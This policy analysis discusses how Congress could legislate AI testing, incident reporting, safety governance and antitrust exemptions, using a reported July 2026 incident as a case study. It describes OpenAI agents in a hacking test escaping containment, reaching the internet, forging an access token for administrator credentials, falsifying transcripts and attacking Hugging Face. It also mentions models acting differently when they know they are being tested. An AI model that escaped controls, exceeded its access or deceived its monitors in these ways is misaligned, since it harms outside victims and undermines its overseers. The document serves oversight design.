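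Before training, when there is no model to test, a regulator could review the developer's plans, including what the training will reward and how the company will contain and monitor its agents. During training, evaluators can test checkpoints, which are saved versions of the unfinished model. They can test again before the company's staff start using the model widely, and before release.

If Congress requires only one test, the best time for it is before a company starts using a model widely in-house. Testing then would cover models that the company never sells, and the results would arrive while it could still limit what the model can reach. But developers make many versions of a model, and fully testing each would be slow and expensive, so the law would need a rule for when a version has changed enough to require a new test.

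Testing also carries risks. The Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's incidents all happened during tests. A law that leads to more tests of models without their safeguards should therefore set containment rules for everyone who runs those tests, including federal agencies.

### What access evaluators need

AI companies have given outsiders considerable access without a law requiring it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave evaluators access to their most capable internal models and to the models' raw chains of thought, the unedited reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Rival companies were evidently able to accept similar terms for a month.

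Anthropic went further on October 15, when it announced that a METR team would get employee-like access. Six METR staff now have company equipment, desks and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require redactions. Dario Amodei had compared such evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The comparison makes Anthropic's arrangement sound stricter than it is, because a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

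The first results show how much redaction can matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, out of a legitimate concern that it could help competitors. METR could disclose that the redactions affected important evidence, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Even so, outsiders cannot check most of the reasons for METR's conclusions.

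A federal law could solve part of this problem by giving the agency the full report and the public a redacted one. The agency could then overrule redactions that protect a company's reputation rather than its trade secrets.

OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on November 16, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. They publish independently and work within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the controls on themselves or on later models. Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment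 Pilot with OpenAI*.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of that. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that the company had not kept its promise. By December 4, Apollo was warning that limits on its access might prevent it from determining whether OpenAI's models can act against users or whether the safeguards would detect it, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo did secure the right to explain its working conditions publicly.

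These arrangements give a drafter a fairly specific list of access rights. Evaluators need access to internal models, the models' raw reasoning, and records of how the company monitors its agents. They also need the right to tell the public when a company has refused a request. A bill should limit how long publication can be delayed, because a finding about a model may be of little use once the company has replaced it. Most importantly, the bill should guarantee access even if the company withdraws its consent, which a private agreement cannot do.

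### What follows a failed test

The law first has to define "failed", and experts with the same evidence may disagree about whether a model has crossed a line. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the danger that AI models could take over much of the work of building better ones. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed the threshold meant to give early warning. If a threshold triggers legal duties, the law has to state who decides whether a model has crossed it and what happens when the evidence is unclear.

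The consequences of failing a test can then increase with the danger. A minor failure might require a fix and a new test, while a serious one could delay release until the agency is satisfied. Delaying release doesn't reduce the risk from a model already running inside the company, so for the worst results the agency would need power to restrict internal use or pause training. Congress could let the agency issue these orders itself, with a quick appeal, or require it to get a court's approval first. Requiring approval first protects developers from mistaken orders but may be too slow to stop an attack like the one in July.

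The Trump administration has already required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. A statute could make such decisions more predictable by specifying what evidence officials need and how a developer can challenge a decision.

### Benchmarks that go out of date

The demand for consistent benchmarks is hard to meet because a fixed test becomes less useful as models improve. A test is saturated once the best models score too high to be told apart. Before the July attack, OpenAI's models had together solved 700 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks at least once. A benchmark written into a statute could be out of date before the agency finished its regulations.

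Saturation matters especially for safety tests. If a model cannot complete the steps of a serious attack, that is good evidence that it is safe to use. Once it can complete all of them, the developer needs another reason to believe it is safe, such as strong safeguards or evidence about how the model behaves.

It is hard to learn from a test how a model will behave elsewhere, because the model may recognise the test and behave better than it otherwise would. Apollo and OpenAI have found that models' awareness of being evaluated affects what they do. A high score for hacking is more informative than a high score for good conduct, because a model cannot complete an attack without the skill to do it.

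A bill should leave specific benchmarks out of the statute. It can specify the dangers to measure, require the same tests for every covered developer in a given period, and tell the agency to replace each test before models' scores approach the maximum. Keeping some old tasks alongside the new ones would allow comparisons over time. A new NIST platform could help. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that it grades models in selected areas on exclusive data. Developers can't train their models on questions they have never seen, but the agency would have to keep adding new ones.

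### False assurance and the advantage to large companies

Critics of testing worry that a passed test will reassure people more than it should. Gyges takes this view of METR's role at Anthropic, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, so presenting METR as a check on the company makes real oversight less likely. Gyges is right about METR's authority, but this is a better argument for a federal law than against one, because Congress can supply the authority and money that a nonprofit lacks.

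Federal oversight cannot supply a science of safety testing that does not yet exist. METR found that much of the redacted evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's researchers were also unsure what to make of it. An honest assessment will often be uncertain, and a certificate would hide that uncertainty. A bill can reduce this problem by requiring evaluators to state how confident they are and what they could not examine. It should also provide that passing a test is no defence if the model later causes harm. Otherwise a developer could use a weak federal test to defeat lawsuits that attorneys general bring under state law.

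The other objection is that compulsory testing favours large companies. A big developer can absorb the cost of a testing department and months of delay more easily than a new competitor. Large companies may also help to write the standards, since they have the most experience with the tests. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the federal centre more money and support. The request may be sincere, but one would expect it from any company that can afford regulation.

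Tying the heaviest duties to a model's abilities is better than the usual answer of exempting small companies, which fails if a small company can train a dangerous model. Public money or a fee that rises with revenue would pay for the tests. Most small companies build on models that others have trained and would never reach the threshold. The few that did would face the same tests as OpenAI and pay less for them, but they would still have to wait for the results. Too few testers would lengthen that wait, so the centre's budget affects competition as well as safety.

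## Requiring incident reports and public investigations

Even good tests will miss some dangers, and in July a test itself caused the harm. The attorneys general's second demand is for a uniform, government-led response to incidents, with public findings.

Investigations would not be government-led if the law left them to the developer or to evaluators it invites. The demand for public findings would also be hard to reconcile with current practice in California and New York, where companies file confidential reports and the state publishes only anonymised summaries. "Uniform" is harder to interpret. The signers probably mean that every developer should face the same rules. The word could also mean a single federal definition that replaces the states' own, but the signers oppose preemption.

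### Reporting and investigating

A bill needs to require developers to report incidents to the government, because officials can't investigate an incident they have never heard of. A developer's report may leave out the most important facts, so the bill also needs to let officials investigate by demanding records, questioning staff and examining the systems involved.

The state AI laws cover reporting much more than investigation. On the reporting forms under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, a developer gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened and whether it involved internal use of a model, so a report on the Hugging Face attack could be one paragraph long.

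California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had to use subpoenas to learn more, and sued OpenAI on November 16. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Bonta's office alleges OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The company allegedly answered the subpoenas with some public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, but if they are right, a federal investigator will need technical staff who know what to ask for, and penalties for incomplete answers.

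METR had much more access to OpenAI by invitation, but only for a period that the company chose. A government investigator should choose that period itself. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to examine, among other things, whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fix would work. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, but suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

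Investigators also need developers to preserve evidence. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk by OpenAI staff, lists the deletion of the agents' messages among the company's repairs in early July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company preserved the affected service's storage, so the messages may have survived. A bill should require developers to keep such records from the moment they suspect an incident.

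### The incident clauses in California and New York

Both states define a "critical safety incident" in the same words, as a comparison of AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the Californian law, with the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) confirms. Any of four events qualifies:

1. Someone accesses, alters or takes a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model responds.
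2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

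The deadlines differ. New York's are in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026).

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred, or after learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has |
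| Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority such as the police | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority such as the police |
| Who receives ordinary reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office within the Department of Financial Services |
| First annual public summary | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2028 |

The duty to report covers every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, whatever its revenue.

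The 24-hour rule applies only when "a critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk, so the event must already meet the definition of an incident. The first three kinds of incident require harm. Unless the fourth applies, a developer that sees a deadly attack coming has no duty to report it under this rule until the attack has hurt someone. A federal bill should apply the 24-hour deadline to imminent risks even when the event doesn't yet meet the definition.

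New York's 72-hour reporting deadline was a compromise. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed California's 15 days and a duty to report only once an incident had definitely happened, but legislators won back the 72 hours and the reasonable-belief test. They did not keep their broader definition of a reportable event. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* summarises the version passed in June 2025, under which a model acting autonomously without a user's request, or a critical failure of technical controls, was reportable if it provided "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no one was injured.

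### The deadlines applied to the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on July 20. If the attack was reportable, California's deadline would have been August 4. New York's deadline would have been 72 hours after OpenAI made the connection, on July 23, if the state's law had been in force. OpenAI told the public in a blog post on July 21, before both dates, but the post does not count as a report to either state's office.

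Even in this simple case, the start of the reporting period is open to dispute. OpenAI says it determined on July 20 that the activity was "likely related" to the break-in. That is enough for a reasonable belief, which starts the period in New York. In California, where the period starts at discovery, a lawyer could argue that the company had discovered only a probable link to the incident and not yet the incident itself.

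It is harder to determine whether either law required a report. The attack was not the first or third kind of incident because it injured nobody. It meets part of the definition of the second kind, since the agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but it did far too little damage. Even the $100 million worth of computing resources that Hugging Face's chief executive requested would be only a tenth of the property damage threshold.

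The remaining possibility is deception, which Arnold and Llerena (2026) considered in July in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They found every element uncertain, because the agents might simply have used every available means to solve their task and public reports did not yet show whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. Evidence from August makes deception easier to argue. METR found small falsifications in some transcripts, and OpenAI disclosed that in June an agent had used a forged access token to obtain administrator credentials for an internal service. The test was designed to elicit hacking, but not deception of OpenAI, so the exception for evaluations probably doesn't apply.

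The requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet, as Arnold and Llerena also concluded. Hundreds of agents coordinated an attack that nobody ordered, which is some evidence that a much worse one is possible. But the law does not specify how much evidence makes an increase material, and the developer makes the first judgment about its own model. California said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). New York uses the same definition, so its shorter deadline would probably have made no difference.

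European law did better in this case. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) write in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the attack was reportable under the EU's AI Act and that OpenAI disclosed it to the European regulator. They warn that future incidents may not be reportable even in the EU.

### Starting the clock in May

OpenAI staff had learned of related activity well before July 20. The table shows when reports would have been due if the reporting period had begun at each discovery, again assuming that the activity was reportable.

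| What OpenAI staff learned | Date (2026) | New York deadline | California deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents are using a message board and reaching the internet | About May 26 | May 29 | June 10 |
| An alert leads to agents in the ExploitGym test | June 27 | June 30 | July 12 |
| An intruder has administrator control of an internal service | July 5 | July 8 | July 20 |
| Suspicious activity is under way inside OpenAI's network | July 19 | July 22 | August 3 |
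| OpenAI's agents probably attacked Hugging Face | July 20 | July 23 | August 4 |

A report on the May activity would have reached either state at least a month before the break-in began on July 11. The length of the deadline matters more for the July 5 discovery, because New York would have received a report on it three days before the break-in began, and California a week after the break-in ended. Neither office could have used these clauses to stop the tests, but an early report would have given officials a reason to question OpenAI.

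But under the existing definition, the reporting period probably would not have begun in May. The agents built their first message board with credentials OpenAI had given them, which involved little deception. They later exploited a flaw to reach the internet, but a developer could easily have denied that this showed a material increase in catastrophic risk. The case for reporting would have been stronger under the 2025 version of New York's bill, because the agents had defeated a control meant to keep them offline.

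Congress also has to choose what a developer must know before the reporting period begins. California's period begins when the developer discovers the incident. New York's can begin earlier, when the developer has learned enough facts to support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, even if its managers have not drawn that conclusion. A "should have known" rule would also count facts that proper monitoring would have revealed. Under that rule, a 72-hour deadline would have fallen on about July 13, the last day of the attack, based on OpenAI's estimate of when its unused monitoring software would have raised the alarm.

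The "should have known" rule keeps companies from benefiting when they don't look for incidents, but it also makes long arguments likely about what adequate monitoring would have found. New York's test is the better basis for a reporting deadline, and Congress could address poor monitoring through a separate duty. The bill should specify whose knowledge counts, because different people at OpenAI knew different things. If the deadline starts to run only when senior managers understand what happened, a company with poor internal communication gets more time to report.

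### Which near misses to include

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) study incident reporting in nine industries, including aviation and nuclear power, and define incidents to include near misses. The argument for including near misses in AI law is unusually strong, because a developer may be the only one who knows that an AI agent escaped and did no damage.

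A definition that covers every failed test or odd output would produce more reports than the agency could handle. A list of observable events would be easier to apply than the states' deception test. It could include cases where an agent enters an outside system without permission, gets past a block on internet access, takes administrator control of the developer's systems or tampers with its monitoring records. Theft of a model's weights should count whether or not anyone gets hurt. Minor cases could go into a periodic summary, as Arnold and Llerena favour for less urgent information. If OpenAI did lose control of its agents more than 80 times, an agency could read a report from the company on each case.

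The list has to include incidents during training and testing. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes a bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, that would require reports only for events outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or misusing a system to find its weaknesses. A company could use that exception to avoid reporting the Hugging Face attack, which happened during a structured test. The exception should cover only behaviour that stays inside the test environment.

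*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI itself urged the state to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for incidents such as breaking into computer systems. The company had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, and one expert said the new rules could protect its lead by burdening competitors. Its support still helps a bill's sponsor, because other developers will find it harder to call the idea unworkable.

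### Who should receive the reports

Who should receive incident reports depends partly on whether Congress wants to learn from incidents or punish those responsible. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely do both well, because people who fear a fine are less likely to volunteer information. In aviation, separate agencies handle the two tasks. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs a confidential reporting system for pilots and other aviation workers, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) enforces the rules.

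A federal AI law could require companies to report serious incidents, with penalties for failing to do so, and give employees a confidential way to report smaller problems. It should also let victims and outsiders file reports, since Hugging Face found the July intrusion before OpenAI did. California and New York accept reports from the public, but their offices are required to review only those from developers.

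A single federal form could also serve the states without overriding their laws. California and New York may both accept compliance with federal reporting rules that are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" their own. A 72-hour federal deadline with New York's reasonable-belief test could satisfy both states, but a 15-day deadline would probably satisfy only California. Developers that use this route in New York must also send the state copies of their federal reports when they file them. Congress could give every state the same right to copies, so that attorneys general could see reports without waiting for a federal agency to forward them.

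### The accident investigation model

A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, a web version of METR's report, wanted a neutral investigator with "NTSB-level access" to AI companies. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates plane crashes and some other transport accidents. It can enter an accident site, inspect records, test equipment and issue subpoenas. Aircraft operators must notify it immediately of accidents and of listed serious incidents, such as a fire in flight or a flight control failure, even if nobody is hurt. They must also preserve the wreckage and records.

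The board looks for causes, not legal fault. Airlines and manufacturers can lend technical experts to an investigation, but can't send lawyers or insurers. Federal law keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, although the board's regulations allow courts to use investigators' factual reports. The board can recommend changes, but ordering them is up to regulators such as the FAA. The Secretary of Transportation must respond within 90 days to recommendations addressed to the department.

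This separation would suit AI incidents because engineers may be more candid if their evidence does not lead directly to a finding of liability. The attorneys general would probably want states to be able to subpoena the underlying records themselves, even if an investigator's conclusions cannot be used in damages suits. Otherwise a company could use a federal safety inquiry to keep evidence from the states.

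The comparison fails in several important ways:

- **Detection.** A plane crash is hard to hide, but an agent's escape may leave traces only in the developer's logs. An AI investigator would depend much more on the duty to report.
- **Speed.** The NTSB often takes a year or more to finish a major investigation. A developer could have replaced the model several times by then, so an AI investigator would need to publish interim findings.
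- **Cause.** Investigators can often trace a crash to a part or a decision. The cause of an agent's behaviour may be spread across training, instructions and the test environment, and outsiders may need to rerun experiments on the developer's computers to separate them.
- **Crime.** The NTSB gives up its lead to the FBI if an accident appears to have been an intentional criminal act. With an AI agent there may be no human intent to settle the matter, so a bill has to state who leads.
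- **Follow-up.** The NTSB's recommendations carry weight partly because a regulator can turn them into binding rules. No federal agency has comparable authority over frontier developers, and an investigator alone would not supply it.

The last difference matters most for the attorneys general's demand, because they want findings that change the industry, and a developer could ignore even an excellent report. A bill could require developers to respond publicly to each recommendation by a fixed date, and let the agency that oversees testing make the important ones mandatory.

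### Publishing findings without helping attackers

The state laws make much less information public than the attorneys general want. Individual incident reports are exempt from public-records laws in both states, and the annual summaries must be anonymised and aggregated. Because there are so few frontier developers, a summary may reveal little more than the number of incidents reported. California's first summary may not mention the Hugging Face attack, because the state decided that the attack fell below the threshold.

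Incident details sometimes need to stay secret for a while. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, a service for distributing software packages, and OpenAI privately told Artifactory's maker about one of them on July 6. Publishing that flaw before the maker could fix it would have endangered other users. It makes sense to warn the maker and likely victims first, then publish the details after a repair. Security concerns will usually justify a delay, but they seldom justify withholding details permanently, except for findings such as a reliable way to get help with a biological weapon.

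Trade secrets need a different rule because they still need protection after the software is repaired. The public needs to know that training rewarded agents for getting around obstacles, but not every detail of how the company trains its models. SB 53 has a useful rule for the safety documents that developers publish. A company that redacts something must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. For incident findings, the investigator should decide what to redact after hearing from the company. The NTSB may not release cockpit recordings, but it publishes the parts of the transcript relevant to the accident. An AI investigator could treat models' raw reasoning the same way.

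Fear of publicity may also make companies report less. Arnold and Llerena note that when disclosure is voluntary, the companies that disclose the most attract the most scrutiny. Compulsory reporting reduces that disadvantage, but a developer may still avoid looking for problems it would have to disclose, which is another reason to require monitoring. Arnold and Llerena also argue that public discussion of the July attack, much of it by people outside government, improved the questions investigators could ask. When part of a report is sensitive, a bill should require officials to publish the rest, because withholding the whole report would lose the benefit of such discussion.

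## Protecting safety decisions from profit pressure and agreeing on the pace of development

Tests and incident reports prevent harm only if someone acts on them. Before the July attack, OpenAI staff had good reasons to keep the cybersecurity tests switched off but restarted them anyway. The attorneys general's third demand, for leaders "unburdened by profit maximization", is about who makes such decisions. This demand and those on international cooperation and anticompetitive behaviour are harder to turn into law than testing or reporting, because Congress can't legislate good judgment or bind a foreign government.

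The Illinois Attorney General's summary does not make clear where the safety leaders would work. They could be federal officials, in which case the rules for the testing agency would meet much of this demand. Connecticut Daily Intel paraphrased the demand as safety leadership insulated from profit pressures, which fits company leaders better because federal officials do not have to maximise profits. A bill that covered only officials would also not cover the people who ran the July tests.

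### The conditions on OpenAI

Two of the signers, Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California, have already negotiated a rule of this kind with OpenAI. The company began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit, and in 2024 it proposed to remove the nonprofit from control of its commercial business. Jennings and Bonta could object because attorneys general supervise charities. After a year of review, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. Both attorneys general then agreed not to oppose the change.

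The terms are in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and in the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with the company. The most relevant are:

- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission. They may not consider stockholders' financial interests.
- A Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit. Its chair may not sit on the company's board, but can attend all of that board's meetings and see its information.
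- The committee can require safety measures, including halting the release of a model that the company's own risk thresholds would allow.
- Within a year, at least one director besides the chair must serve only on the nonprofit's board.
- Senior company staff must be available to meet Bonta's office quarterly, and the nonprofit must give the office 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control.

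The rule for directors is the closest existing text to "unburdened by profit maximization". Directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance stockholders' interests against the mission. OpenAI's directors are not allowed to do this on safety questions, which gives a director legal justification for delaying a profitable model for safety reasons.

A bill could copy the rule but should name safety itself as the only consideration, because a company whose mission is to spread the benefits of AI could cite that mission as a reason to release a model quickly. Congress could also apply the rule to every frontier developer. Jennings and Bonta had leverage over OpenAI because it was a charity, and they have no such leverage over Google or Meta.

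### How the conditions have worked

OpenAI has narrowly met the condition on directors. It appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to the nonprofit's board on September 9, 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. Two of the nonprofit's 11 directors now serve only there, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a review by critics of the company a year after the agreement. The other nine also sit on the company's board. California's memorandum required "at least one current" director to serve only the nonprofit, which could mean a director already on the board in 2025. The critics count Christiano anyway, and Delaware's wording clearly allows it. A statute should still avoid the ambiguity.

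Having two separate directors may not make the nonprofit independent. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. *OpenAI Report Card* also describes a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, signed about two months after the agreement, when Sam Altman and two other OpenAI leaders held Cerebras shares. The memorandum requires robust conflict-of-interest policies but lets OpenAI decide what they contain.

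The safety committee had its powers throughout the summer of 2026, but they did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face. One reason may be that the memorandum mentions halting a release, while the attack came from an internal test. The committee's general power to require safety measures may have covered tests too, but it could have used that power only if the warnings about the agents had reached it. After the attack, OpenAI put its review of the incident under the committee's oversight, according to Connecticut Daily Intel.

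The critics also fault OpenAI for dissolving four safety teams in about two years, one of them just before the attack. The agreement should have required OpenAI to staff its safety committee properly. The critics claim that it does, but the memorandum contains no such clause. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned over the restructuring, doubted that a few part-time directors were enough for the committee's job.

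OpenAI halted the roll-out of a new model over safety concerns in late September (Science Media Centre, *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*). *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch* (Smith, 2026) identified the model as GPT-6.1 Astra. The halt would be good evidence for the 2025 conditions if the committee ordered it or if executives expected the committee to do so. But executives could equally have made the decision alone, after two months of public anger about the attack.

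Bonta's office needed more than the right to regular meetings. *Rob Bonta* (Cheng, 2026) quoted him on September 30 calling scrutiny of OpenAI and Anthropic "a top priority". Within days his office had subpoenaed OpenAI for details about the security of its models (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). When Bonta sued in November, the caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cited the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which apply to any company. He blamed the attack on a culture that put growth before safety. If he is right, a year of telling directors to ignore stockholders on safety had not changed how people below the board made decisions.

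The memorandum sets no penalty for a breach, although either side can take a dispute to a San Francisco court. A federal version should include penalties and give the committee a budget, staff and direct access to incident records. It should also state that the committee can stop training, testing and internal use as well as release.

### Committees, officers and whistleblowers

A committee is best suited to large, infrequent decisions, such as whether to release a model. It can include people with no shares in the company, and executives can't easily dismiss it. But it meets only occasionally, and staff handling alerts made the most important decisions of June and July within hours.

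A named officer could make those decisions. The officer would receive every serious alert, have the authority to stop a test at once, and sign a statement before each major training run that the containment and monitoring were adequate. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 similarly required chief executives and finance chiefs to certify company accounts personally, with criminal penalties for knowingly false certifications. If OpenAI had had such an officer, the June 27 alert about the ExploitGym test would have gone to the person who had signed the statement on containment and monitoring.

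The officer usually reports to the chief executive, which weakens the position. A bill could require the safety committee to approve the officer's appointment, pay and dismissal, and bar any bonus tied to revenue or release dates. It could also require the company to notify the federal agency whenever someone overrules the officer. A company could still hire somebody junior to take the blame, so the law should give the officer control over the computers and staff involved. It could define "experienced" as a minimum number of years in AI safety or security, but too strict a rule would leave very few candidates, most of them former employees of the same handful of companies.

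Whistleblower protection is useful when the committee and the officer both fail. California already protects some AI workers and New York has a reporting portal, but a federal law could cover everyone who works on a frontier model, including contractors. It has to protect reports of serious danger as well as crimes, because much dangerous AI development is legal. It should also void contracts that punish people for speaking. Until 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit agreements to strip departing employees of their vested shares if they criticised the company.

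These tools work best together, and the officer probably adds the most to what OpenAI already has. None of them can remove a company's need for money, because developers pay for computing power with investment or sales. A safety leader who owns no shares will still know that colleagues could lose their jobs if a delay is long. Congress can remove a leader's personal financial interest in a decision, but that is a narrower aim than the attorneys general's phrase suggests.

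### Antitrust law and joint slowdowns

A company that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals, so a lab that wants to be careful has a reason to seek an agreement with them. In September, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman both called for AI development to slow down, and OpenAI decided to delay selling shares to the public, as Huo reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). Each company is free to slow its own work, but an agreement between them to slow down might break the law.

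The Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement among the leading labs to cap training or delay new models would limit what customers can buy and might keep prices up. The Justice Department can bring civil or criminal cases, and customers who lose money can sue for three times their losses.

A safety motive is a poor defence in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap and dangerous construction. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was itself harmful, and left that question to Congress. There was good reason to be suspicious of agreements between competitors. In 1969 the Justice Department had accused the large American carmakers of using a joint research programme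 to hold back pollution controls, and the carmakers settled. A court might be more lenient about a short pause in AI development with a clear safety purpose, but a lab's lawyers couldn't promise that.

Less ambitious cooperation carries much less legal risk. Labs can usually share warnings about attacks or methods for testing models, as long as they don't also discuss prices, customers or release plans. They can also lobby together for regulation, which the Supreme Court has long protected. In less clear cases, a company can ask the Justice Department whether it would object, but the answer does not stop private plaintiffs or states from suing.

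Congress has several ways to deal with the problem:

- **A mandatory limit.** Companies that obey the same law are not conspiring, so they need no exemption. This is the cleanest solution, but Congress would have to decide on the limit itself or let an agency do so.
- **A supervised exemption.** Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets companies make voluntary agreements for national defence under government sponsorship. Antitrust officials must first find that a less restrictive agreement wouldn't serve the purpose, and they monitor how companies carry it out. Those who comply have a defence against antitrust claims.
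- **Reduced liability.** The National Cooperative Research and Production Act limits damages for joint research that companies report to the government. It suits joint safety research. It was not written for agreements to stop research, and it excludes most restrictions on what members may study outside the venture.

Most states have their own antitrust laws, which the attorneys general enforce. If Congress exempted a slowdown only from federal antitrust law, a state could still sue over it. Section 708 also provides a defence against similar state laws, but a bill that copied it would preempt state law, and the letter opposes preemption without stating any exception. A sponsor should ask the signers whether they would accept a narrow override here. A mandatory federal limit would avoid most of this conflict.

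Cooperation could also protect the leading companies. If they agree that nobody may train a model above a certain level, a newcomer can't overtake them, and their existing models earn money for longer. They could agree to safety standards that only they can afford, or agree not to hire each other's researchers and call that a security measure. Any exemption should therefore be temporary and cover only named safety measures. Officials should attend the meetings and publish the agreements, and smaller developers should be able to join or object. The Federal Trade Commission could review the effect on prices, wages and new entrants before any renewal.

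"Safeguards against anticompetitive behavior" could also cover conduct unrelated to safety cooperation, such as a company with scarce computing power denying it to a rival. Existing antitrust law already covers much of that. Rules for joint safety work are still the more natural reading, given the demand's place in the letter, and a bill without them would probably not meet the demand.

### What Congress can do about pace alone

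The federal government has already slowed the release of one American model. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approved access customer by customer because of security concerns. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol still joined the attack on Hugging Face the next month, and limiting a model's release doesn't necessarily affect how quickly a company builds the next one.

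To control development itself, a statute could cap the computing power used in a training run. A cap is fairly easy to check because large runs need large data centres, but it would slow progress less each year as developers find ways to get more from the same computers. Alternatively, the statute could let a developer start a larger run only after showing that it can contain and monitor its current models. This would slow careless companies more than careful ones. It is also close to the principle that OpenAI's chief scientist has endorsed, and it fits the phrase "an intentional pace" better than a fixed cap does.

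Preventing harmful superintelligence is harder. Progressive lawmakers have proposed a ban on superintelligence, according to the Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報 (*23州促國會監管AI 警告潛在風險*, 2026). Such a ban would have to take effect before there is a superintelligent model to test, so legislators would have to rely on warning signs, such as how much of a lab's research its models can do without people. The attorneys general wrote "harmful", which may mean they would accept superintelligence with adequate proof of safety. If so, a total ban would go further than they asked.

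Congress has less control over diplomacy. It can call on the president to seek an agreement, create an envoy's post, pay for the work and demand regular reports. But presidents of both parties have treated orders to negotiate as advisory, and courts have generally left negotiations to the president. A treaty would also need a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

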